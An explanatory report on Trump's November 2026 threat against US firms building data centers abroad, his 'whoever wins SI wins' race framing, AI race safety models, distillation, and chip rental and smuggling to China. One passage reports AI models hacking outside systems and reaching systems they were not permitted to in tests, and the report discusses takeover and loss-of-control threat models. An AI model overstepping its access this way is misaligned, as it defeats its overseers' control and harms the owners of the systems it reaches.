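# Why Trump Tied His November 2026 Threat Against Overseas Data Centers to the Superintelligence Race With China

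## What Trump said after the Shenzhen summit

On 20 November 2026, President Donald Trump told reporters at the White House that he would stop American companies from building data centers in other countries, or tax them heavily if they went ahead. A day earlier, he had met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in the Chinese city of Shenzhen. He gave competition with China as a reason, saying that China would "take all of them" if data centers went abroad. He also said he had not yet told his officials about the plan.

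Trump's threat was against data centers, the buildings where companies develop and run artificial intelligence. He calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and since September 2026 his administration has used that name for AI of every kind, including ordinary chatbots. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean only AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. When Trump talks about winning SI, he may therefore mean the existing AI industry or a future machine, and he does not always make clear which.

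### Data centers and the work they do

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. In an AI data center, specialized chips do most of the computing, each carrying out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Fast cables link the chips so that thousands can work on one job. Engineers compare sites by computing capacity, the amount of AI calculation the chips can do. They express it as a number of chips, as chip performance or as the electric power the site can draw.

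The chips are used to train models and to run them. In training, the developer feeds in large amounts of text, images or practice problems, and a program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers a little at a time until the output improves. A big training run occupies a great many chips for weeks or months, and their location makes little difference to the eventual users. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Each question typed into a chatbot is processed in a data center, and the answer comes back over the internet. Distance adds a delay, called latency, so companies have some reason to run inference near their customers.

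The few companies that run data centers on the largest scale, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, are known as hyperscalers. They use some of their capacity for their own products and rent much of the rest to other firms. A data center, its owner and its user can therefore easily be in three different countries. For example, a startup in one country can train a model on chips that an American company keeps in another.

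The hyperscalers have been building data centers abroad for years, mostly for practical reasons. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, cites three from Ina Fried, a colleague at the news site Axios: reliability, low latency, and laws in some places that require companies to process data locally. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet, all have data centers overseas, according to Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026). There is still plenty of construction in the United States, where Bragg reports 4,000 working data centers as of December 2025 and almost 3,000 more under construction or planned.

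Economists at the bank UBS estimate that the biggest technology firms could spend up to $1.8 trillion on AI in 2027, most of it on data centers. The Associated Press reported the estimate in its running coverage of the day, which the Orlando radio station WDBO published as *The Latest* (2026).

### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin met on Thursday 19 November at Kylin Villa, a state guesthouse in Shenzhen, alongside the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC). The leaders of the three countries had never met as a group before, which Trump said he learned from the press. According to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026), they reached agreements on energy and nuclear risks but remained divided over Ukraine, Iran and trade. Trump said they talked about the "responsibility" of being the three largest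 nuclear powers, CBS News reported the day after the meeting.

After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work on joint guardrails for AI, but he gave no details.

Presidents usually take questions at the end of a foreign trip, but Trump did not formally do so in China, according to *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin* (Ordoñez, 2026), a report for the public broadcaster NPR. He took questions in Washington instead. A later version of the report was headlined *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*.

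### The news conference

On Friday, Trump held his first news conference since the midterm elections, in which Democrats had won control of Congress. He spoke for nearly an hour and a half in the White House briefing room, with Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio beside him. Rosenberg (2026), in *10 Top Takeaways From Trump's Wild, Wide-Ranging Friday News Conference*, found much of it baffling. Data centers were one of many topics, which included healthcare, film tax incentives and air traffic control. Nothing suggests that Trump had prepared a policy on data centers beforehand.

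*Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, has the fullest set of quotations. Trump first said, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries." He immediately retracted this. "If they do that, they can," he said, but the government would put "a tremendous tax" on them.

In another passage, Trump returned to the ban and spoke of punishment rather than a tax. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026), the main Associated Press story, quotes him as saying that data centers would not go abroad "because China will take all of them". He promised "tremendous penalties on companies that try and do it", which goes further than the tax remark because "try" would cover a company that had only made plans.

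Reporters interpreted Trump's remarks differently. WDBO's headline described him as blocking American companies from building abroad. Inquisitr took him to mean a tax, not an outright ban. Bragg wrote that he would do one or the other. The remarks support each of these readings. He may also have meant a tax so high that nobody would choose to pay it, which would fit most of them. Trump said of the companies building data centers that "they're making so much money they don't know what to do with it", and a firm in that position can absorb an ordinary tax and build anyway.

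Trump's only concrete example was a company he did not name that wanted to build in Finland. According to Mollman (2026) in the Newsweek article *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, Trump said his administration would not let the project go ahead.

The company was very probably Google, which had announced a large investment in Finnish data centers in September. Trump had already complained about it by name. ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, describes a 14 September post on Truth Social, Trump's social network. He wrote that Google wanted to build in Finland because it found American permits too hard to get. He was "not happy" and wanted the company to reconsider. He added that AI and data centers would drive the economy more powerfully than oil, gold, diamonds or even the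 internet had. The summit gave him an occasion to talk about China and data centers together, but it can't have been what first turned him against building abroad, because he objected to the Finnish project at least two months earlier.

Trump also said the United States would join a new SI accelerator with Australia, India and Japan, its partners in the Quad, only "on a limited basis", because "we're keeping it in this country". Like Finland, these are friendly countries, so his wish to keep AI at home evidently extends beyond places where China has influence.

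Trump called the plan "a breaking story" and said, "I haven't even said that to my people." He added that he was telling them now and, according to Inquisitr, noted that many of them were in the room. If he had not told them before, no department had been drafting a tax or a ban on his instructions. On Monday of that week, however, his government had issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, meaning their use over the internet by someone who does not possess them. Daly and Cooper describe the rules as the latest step in limiting China's ability to train its best models on American chips. Trump did not explain how these rules on who can use chips would fit with his Friday remark, which was about where American companies build data centers.

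### What he left open

Trump left out most of what a company would need to know about the tax. International Business Times' *Trump Threatens 'Tremendous Tax' On US Tech Firms Building AI Data Centers* (2026) noted that he gave no rate or timetable and did not mention enforcement. Mollman added that Trump had not said which companies the tax would cover. Bragg noted that Trump did not say whether he would go to Congress, which holds the power to tax, or try to use powers he already had.

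The coverage also doesn't mention existing sites, which may matter to the hyperscalers as much as the rate. A tax on new construction would spare their current foreign capacity and might make it more valuable, while a tax on operating abroad would hit investments they made years ago under different rules. It is also unclear how the tax would treat adding a hall to an existing campus, finishing a half-built one, or renting space in a building that a foreign company owns. Trump said "build", which, read strictly, would let an American firm lease as much foreign capacity as it liked without paying the tax.

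He also did not distinguish between training and inference, or between countries. As he worded it, the threat applied equally to a huge training site in the Persian Gulf and to a modest data center in Germany that handles local customers' queries.

The White House did not add the missing details that day. On Friday evening it published a written summary, *At Press Briefing, President Trump Touts Historic Wins for Americans* (2026), whose full headline mentions healthcare but not data centers. Stan compared the summary with the briefing and found that it repeated the data center remarks, so the press office was at least not disowning them. But Stan found no policy on the subject in any of the White House's releases from that Friday. On Monday 23 November, Hale's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* (2026) still described a ban that Trump was looking to impose. Unlike an executive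 order, a bill or a notice from the Commerce or Treasury Department, a press release repeating the president's words gives companies nothing to comply with.

### The reasons he gave

Trump gave several reasons during the briefing without arranging them into an argument. They are best considered separately because they rest on different facts, and some would still be valid if others failed.

In his grandest claim, which did not mention data centers, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins." He was describing AI as a race with a single prize, which explains why he might accept large sacrifices to stay ahead.

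Trump's one reason that does mention buildings is that China would "take all of them". It is unclear what he meant by "take". He may have meant that Chinese companies would use the chips, either by renting them or by buying them through a front. That worry was behind the rules his administration had issued on Monday. It was also in the news because, as Rainey (2026) recalls in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside*, Nvidia processors had recently turned up in China despite a law against selling them there. He may instead have meant that China would gain control of the sites, through ownership or pressure on the host country. Or he may have meant that China would win the business by attracting data centers once they start leaving the United States. Evidence for one of these readings would do little to support the others. The first is the most charitable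 because it is closest to what his own government was already acting on.

Trump also had chipmaking in mind as a precedent. Letting it move abroad, he said, "was very destructive to our country", and he evidently feared that the same would happen with data centers. At the same news conference he said that the United States was "10 years ahead of China in chipmaking". The two remarks are in tension, but they don't quite contradict each other. He credited the ten-year lead to Nvidia, which designs its chips and pays other companies, chiefly in Taiwan, to manufacture them. The United States lost much of the manufacturing but kept the lead in design. Anyone who uses chips as a warning about data centers therefore has to explain whether moving data centers abroad would resemble the loss of manufacturing or the continued lead in design.

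Trump's last reason was jobs and money at home. "We want them to build it here," he said. He told towns to stop blocking data centers and bargain with the developers: "Make them pay you." He said builders in Louisiana were paying teachers $50,000 to get a project approved, and residents elsewhere were getting $10,000 each. He also said companies would build their own power plants and local electricity would get cheaper. Much of what he said about data centers was an appeal to the towns that would host them. ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026) describes hostility to data centers as a potent issue in the election held a few weeks before he spoke.

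Construction at home creates jobs and has raised wages for electricians and other skilled trades. The whole economy gains less than the spending suggests, because most of the equipment is imported. WDBO reported Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment will add 1 percentage point to American growth in 2026, but only 0.2 points after subtracting imports.

This economic reason would apply even without China. It would make a data center in Finland as unwelcome as one anywhere else, and a tax would be a sensible tool because it would either bring the project home or raise revenue. The tax makes much less sense if the real reason is that China would take the computers, since a company could pay it and still build the data center, and China could still take it. Bragg thought Trump seemed torn between warning about China and praising Xi, who Trump said had congratulated the United States on its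 superintelligence.

Trump also left out a step in his reasoning from the race to the data centers. Rainey summarizes Trump's view as a belief that the most advanced AI must stay in American hands, but American companies would own the data centers he wants to prevent. The threat follows from the race only if it matters which country the computers are in, even when an American firm owns them and decides who may use them.

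## The claim that whoever wins superintelligence wins

Trump's case for keeping data centers at home starts from his remark that "whoever wins SI wins". Whether he is right depends on what he means by SI.

### What Trump means by SI

Trump tried out the name "super intelligence" in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The name was government policy a week after the speech.

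On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the order leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), from Inside the Suits, quotes a further sentence in the order, under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms.

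*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that SI covers whatever federal law already counts as AI, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. This includes both a bank's fraud detector and the strongest chatbot. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal definition for Congress. The deadline is 28 November, according to Inside the Suits, eight days after the news conference. So when Trump made his remark about winning, SI still officially meant AI of every kind.

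The order's preamble, by contrast, justifies the new name by citing the abilities of "today's frontier systems", the most capable models, and declares "a new era of Super Intelligence". Trump was therefore renaming a whole technology based on its most advanced examples.

When a reporter asked that day who should be accountable if an AI agent committed a crime such as hacking, Trump corrected the term. "It's not AI, it's SI," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Donald Trump Speaks with Reporters After AI Luncheon* (2026).

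The lunch had brought together the heads of the largest American AI companies to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. They agreed that companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behavior during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would test the same controls, and a board committee would receive all the reports. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but Trump told the reporters he thought it was "morally binding". The Accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, so "super intelligence" means something narrower in its title than in the order Trump signed the same day.

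The technical sense of "superintelligence" is older. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized it with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the AI companies now have their own variants, Giella notes.

The overlap between the two senses has caused trouble in Congress. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence. He meant the technical sense, but as the government now uses the term, a ban on SI would also outlaw spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would keep the term for models that had reached or come close to the high bar of superintelligence. Trump moves between the senses. On 4 December he said, "It's not artificial, it's super," and then added, "Sometimes it might be too super," a concern that fits only the technical sense.

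If SI means all AI, it's hard to say what winning would be, just as it would be for electricity. One country can have the best models while another has more businesses using them, and a country that falls behind one year can recover the next. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, was closer to this meaning. It predicted that the country with the "largest AI ecosystem" would set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. Those advantages vary with the size of the ecosystem, so a country in second place would have a good share of them too.

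If "SI" means superintelligence, the race may at least have a finish line, because a system that outdoes the best human scientists might give its owner a lead that no one else could close. Trump's remark is much more plausible on this reading, but it gives him less reason to object to data centers in general. A data center that trains frontier models matters a great deal to such a race, while one that answers customers' questions in Germany matters much less.

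### How a small lead could become permanent

The idea predates the AI industry. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Each machine could then design a better one, a process he called an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom later argued that whoever controlled the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.

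Today's version of the argument begins with computing capacity. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each one predicted text it had not seen. The error fell smoothly as the computing used for training rose, by about 11% for each tenfold increase. Models that predict text slightly better have turned out to be much more useful, and the regularity of the improvement gave companies a reason to spend heavily on chips. On the same curve, though, doubling the computing cuts the error by only 3 or 4%, so a country doesn't get models twice as good just by having twice as many chips.

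Better models then speed up research on AI. Much of that research is writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results, and a model can help with all three. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in October 2025 that AI was already writing about 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. Faster coding won't help much if researchers are waiting for chips to run an experiment. But if each model shortens the work on the next, progress accelerates. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control of the process if it were fully unconstrained, Giella reports.

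A lab that is slightly ahead benefits from the acceleration earlier than its rivals do, so by the time they reach its present level, it is much further ahead. But they will still reach that level unless the leader stops them. To win outright, the leader has to turn better AI into power that others can't match, for instance by building superior weapons or disabling a rival's project with cyberattacks. The conclusion depends on this step, but people who make the argument often pass over it quickly.

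If each AI model speeds up work on the next, a constant six-month lead can produce a growing gap in capability. Suppose the leading lab's AI is at level 1 today, and its level doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, then in 1.5. A rival follows the same schedule six months late. The leader's level is 1.4 times the rival's after a year and almost five times after 22.5 months, though the rival is still only six months behind.

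Now suppose the rival learns from the leader's publications and products, which lets it move one and a half times as fast as the leader did through ground the leader has already covered. In 12 months it completes 18 months of the schedule, which closes the six-month gap. From then on it has nothing left to copy and keeps pace with the leader.

| Months from now | Leader's level | Rival's level without copying | Rival's level with copying |
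|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 16 |

Progress accelerates equally in both versions, so the different outcomes depend on the assumption that the leader can keep its progress to itself. They also depend on when copying starts, since a rival that started only in month 18 would still be at less than a third of the leader's level by month 22.5. In reality, the intervals couldn't keep halving as they do here, because the leader's level would reach infinity in month 24. At some point a shortage of chips or electricity, or the time that experiments take, would slow the leader down. If that happened early, the rival would reach the same plateau six months later without copying anything.

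### The argument in American policy

Putin, whom Trump met in Shenzhen, made nearly the same remark in September 2017, when he told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that he would not like to see anyone hold a monopoly.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence before China did. The term usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

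Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the longest case for such a race that June in *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that automated AI research would compress years of progress into a much shorter time, and that even a modest lead in superintelligence would decide a military contest. He also argued that the United States should build its largest computing clusters on its own soil, which makes him one of the few writers to connect the race with the location of data centers, as Trump did. But he was worried about authoritarian states housing the clusters and about theft of the models, neither of which would be much reason to stop a data center in Finland.

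Amodei has been more tentative than Trump, who made the claim without qualification. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei argued that if China could not get enough chips, the United States and its allies might take a temporary lead. Because AI can help make better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He called this a possibility and said it was unclear whether the lead would last.

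Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accepted that superintelligence could be decisive but came to nearly the opposite conclusion about racing for it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and the third author is the same Alexandr Wang who now works at Meta. They argued that a government that saw a rival about to build superintelligence would have good reason to stop the project. If the rival kept control of its superintelligence, the government would be at the rival's mercy, and if the rival lost control, everyone would be in danger. The government could start with espionage and cyberattacks and go as far as bombing the data centers.

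*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a government racing openly for a monopoly on superintelligence is likely to provoke sabotage before it can win. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends that the United States rely on this deterrence while keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists and building up its own chip industry.

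The standoff the paper describes has weaknesses. It works only if each side can tell how close the other is to superintelligence, and a decisive improvement in software might be invisible from outside. Sabotage is also harder when a developer can move a training run to another site. Still, the paper exposes an omission in Trump's slogan. He treats the race as if the loser would accept the result, but China, with nuclear weapons and skilled hackers, would have other options.

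### How followers keep up

The easiest way to catch up is to copy a stronger model through distillation. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need to see the stronger model's internal numbers, or weights.

The Chinese company DeepSeek found that a smaller model improved much more by imitating a stronger one than by practicing on its own. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, about four months after OpenAI had shown the first prominent model of that kind. DeepSeek also trained a smaller model in two ways. When the smaller model practiced on problems by itself, it solved 47% of the questions in a hard American school mathematics competition. When it was trained on R1's answers instead, it solved about 73%.

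The same researchers cautioned that going beyond the existing frontier might still take stronger starting models and more computing. Distillation can help a follower catch up without giving it a way to pull ahead. A leader can also make distillation harder by finding and blocking the accounts used for it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Keeping the best model private would be the surest defense, but the company would give up the sales that pay for its chips.

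Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, as DeepSeek did with R1. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and adapt the models, and no government can recall the published weights. This makes leading Chinese models available in other countries, including the United States, and makes it harder for a Chinese company to keep any lead it gains.

The measured gap between American and Chinese models fits this picture better than it fits a runaway leader. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, based on scores from a site where users vote between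 two anonymous answers. In late 2026 the strongest models with published weights are Chinese, and they remain some months behind the strongest American models.

A lag measured in months is small beside the "10 years" that Trump claims for American chipmaking. China has far less computing capacity, so its developers have evidently found other ways to stay close. These figures cover only models that the public can use, and the American labs may have a longer lead in models they have not released. A steady lag over three years also does not rule out a sudden widening, because the argument for a single winner is about what happens once AI does most of the research. In the calculation above, the rival that could not copy did not appear far behind for the first year.

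### Whether being first is what pays

Other critics think the race is about the wrong thing. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that benefit most from technologies with many uses are those that spread them most widely through their economies. On his account, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century mainly because it trained many ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to work across industries, and making the most celebrated inventions mattered less. His theory implies that governments should worry more about how many firms can use a good AI model than about who trained the best one.

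*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that new technologies spread slowly because companies have to reorganize their work around them and, in fields such as medicine, also show that they are safe. Electricity took decades to change factories for similar reasons. If AI spreads nearly as slowly, a six-month lead in the laboratory will disappear long before it could make a country more powerful.

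These objections are strong if SI means all of AI, but weaker against superintelligence, which might do much of the reorganizing itself and could matter to a military well before ordinary firms adopted it. A supporter of Trump's view can accept Ding's account of the nineteenth century and reply that superintelligence, unlike a steam engine, might design its own successor.

### What racing does to safety

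A race can also be dangerous for the side that wins it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a game theory model to work out how careful competing developers would be. Each team has a capability, *c*, between zero and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

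The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets nothing. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the best team is ahead of the next by *Δ*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own to just below *s* − *Δ*. Its payoff is then almost *s* − *Δ*, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it loses, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team does better by cutting safety whenever *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can't go above that level without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader takes a fifth of the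 possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If *e* is 0.2 or below, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

More teams generally raise the chance of disaster in this setting, because the top two are likely to be closer in skill. With complete enmity and *μ* = 1, the average chance of disaster is two-thirds for two teams and five-sixths for five. A larger *μ* makes the race safer because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

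The model's most surprising result is that disaster is less likely when two such teams know neither their own capability nor the other's than when they know everything. Without that information, the chance of disaster is one-half. A team that knows it is just behind has a clear reason to take one more risk, but a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether the risk would change anything.

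The model supports part of the case for racing, since a leader with a big enough lead can be careful. Aschenbrenner likewise called for an American lead large enough to leave time for safety work. In the model, the danger is greatest when the leaders are close and each dreads the other's victory, which seems to fit two hostile powers a few months apart.

But the model assumes the point in dispute, that there is exactly one winner and no catching up afterward. If a follower can have a comparable system half a year later, losing harms it less. In the model, that amounts to a lower *e*, which lets both sides be more cautious. Trump's slogan that whoever wins SI wins instead gives Washington and Beijing more reason to take risks if both believe it, whether or not it is true.

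Some evidence suggests that American companies face such pressure. On the day they signed the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions the report and summarizes the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*" Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed tests in which their models reached systems they were not supposed to. None of this proves that competition caused the failures, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

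An agreement like the Accord is one answer to the problem in the model, because no team falls behind by meeting a minimum level of safety if every team meets it. Amodei called the Accord only "a start". No Chinese company signed, so it does nothing to reassure an American developer worried about being overtaken from abroad.

### The guardrails Trump discussed with Xi

The joint guardrails that Trump mentioned at the same news conference seem inconsistent with a race that only one country can win. Stan reports that he also put the United States and China ahead of everyone else, with "no third place" behind them. If only those two countries are competing, an agreement between them could cover most frontier AI development.

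A rival can want to win and still want safety rules. In the racing model, even bitter enemies get nothing after a disaster, so both gain from a rule that makes them more careful, as long as it doesn't change who is ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons on much the same basis. But governments that really believed the winner would take everything would find such a rule difficult to keep. Each would have a powerful reason to cheat and would want to inspect the other's training runs before slowing its own.

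The United States was already cautious about international rules. Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid creating new international structures that could constrain innovation in SI, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. A deal between two leaders could avoid that objection because it would not need a new institution. But US officials had told CNBC before the summit that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement.

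Xi has talked more readily about cooperation, though in general terms. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 18 November he called on Asia-Pacific economies to deepen their coordination on AI and the digital economy. At the APEC meeting a year earlier, he had promoted a Chinese proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, the kind of body that Kratsios argued against. Trump says Xi has now taken up the term "super intelligence" as well, according to *Trump Threatens to Tax Tech Firms That Build Data Centers* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Using the term does not commit Xi to Trump's view of the race. In his 18 November speech, Xi praised Chinese AI for reaching "millions of households", which is closer to Ding's idea of success than to Trump's.

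The declaration the three leaders adopted in Shenzhen dealt mainly with UN reform, more refining of fossil fuels and limits on the International Criminal Court, according to the Korean news report *트럼프 "시진핑·푸틴과 '매우 중대한' 회담…중국과 AI 규제 논의* (권, 2026). The best public evidence for the guardrails is therefore Trump's own account, which he also gave to NBC News by phone just before he flew home. He said he and Xi had agreed it would be positive to have at least minimal guardrails.

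The two countries have named a specific limit before. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to check compliance, but the limit was easy to understand. When NBC asked Trump what the minimum would be this time, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions.

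## How data centers abroad could help China

Even if superintelligence is a race with one winner, an American data center in Finland affects the race only if China can benefit from the data center. Trump's only explanation was that China "will take all of them".

China could gain from data centers abroad by renting their computing capacity, smuggling out their chips, getting control of the sites or winning the customers that American companies had hoped to serve. Spies could also copy the AI models stored there.

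Trump's words best fit a loss of business, since "them" refers to data centers and the precedent he gave was chipmaking. His words also fit seizure, though he named no country where it might happen. Renting and smuggling fit less well because neither involves taking a data center, but there is much stronger evidence for both.

### Renting chips over the internet

To train a model on rented chips, a Chinese company uploads its data and code to a data center abroad, runs the job there and downloads the finished weights, so the chips never enter China. Until November 2026 this was generally legal. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, decided that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing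 Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore use them in Malaysia.

TechSpot reported that the large Chinese developers Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had moved training of their models to data centers abroad run by non-Chinese operators. A data center executive in Singapore called it "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers. *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by Introl, a company that installs data center equipment, describes two other deals. INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent secured the use of 15,000 through the Japanese company Datasection.

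A model trained on rented chips is as good as one trained on chips the company owns, but renting has drawbacks. The customer may have to share capacity and wait for the operator to install new hardware, as Tom's Hardware noted when Chinese developers were negotiating for Nvidia's Rubin systems in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The United States can also cut off rented chips later by refusing to supply the operator, but it can't recall chips already in China. Some people would leave renting legal for that reason, and because it earns money for American suppliers and their partners and gives Chinese companies less reason to buy from Huawei. However, a cutoff wouldn't affect any model the customer has already trained and downloaded.

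Nobody knows how much capacity Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between about 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The low figure is based on deals journalists have uncovered. The high figure is an upper limit because it is the paper's estimate of all the American chips available to rent anywhere at the end of 2025.

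The true number is probably much nearer the bottom of the range. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a colleague of the analyst Aqib Zakaria says Zakaria estimated that China had access to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents in total, including smuggled chips and Western cloud services. The colleague, who hadn't seen that figure, counted workloads instead of chips and arrived at 2.8 million. Chinese companies can't be renting 9 million if they use fewer than 3 million altogether. Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies that about 2 million were in China itself at the end of 2025, which would leave somewhat less than a million for rental. This is only a rough estimate because it combines two teams' methods.

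Whether renting out a data center abroad helps China depends on who the customers are, and an American owner can rent to a Chinese company just as a Malaysian owner can. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, ByteDance is the largest customer of the American company Oracle, and the two companies' largest joint cluster is in Southeast Asia. The cluster was due to reach the equivalent of about 250,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or more than half a million H100s, in the summer of 2026.

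Moving every data center to the United States would not, by itself, keep Chinese customers off the chips, because a Chinese company could also rent chips in Virginia. It is unclear whether American export law covers that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* explains that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, is meant to extend export controls to some foreign use of computers located in the United States.

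### Smuggling the chips

Chip diversion begins with a sale that looks legal. A company in a country allowed to buy advanced chips orders servers for its own data center, and some of those servers then go to China, often through other firms and with false paperwork. China gains more from diverted chips than from rented ones, because American suppliers and inspectors can't reach the chips once they are in China.

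Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would have been about 3% of the world's stock, roughly what Elon Musk's AI company xAI had at the time, and a third of all the AI computing capacity in China. The bottom of the range is close to what indictments and investigative reporting already show, and the top would mean that most of China's AI computing capacity was smuggled.

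Malaysia appears to be an important route for servers into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of about $3 billion seems large for a bookkeeping difference, but it isn't proof of wrongdoing, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

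Megaspeed, the best-known suspect, is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centers in Southeast Asia. American officials believe it may also have passed chips to China, which it denies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that its deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers that went through its port to Malaysia.

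Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that smugglers were geting the company's most advanced chips into China. But on 3 December 2026, two weeks after Trump's threat, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled." He had resigned in November after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, and had since returned.

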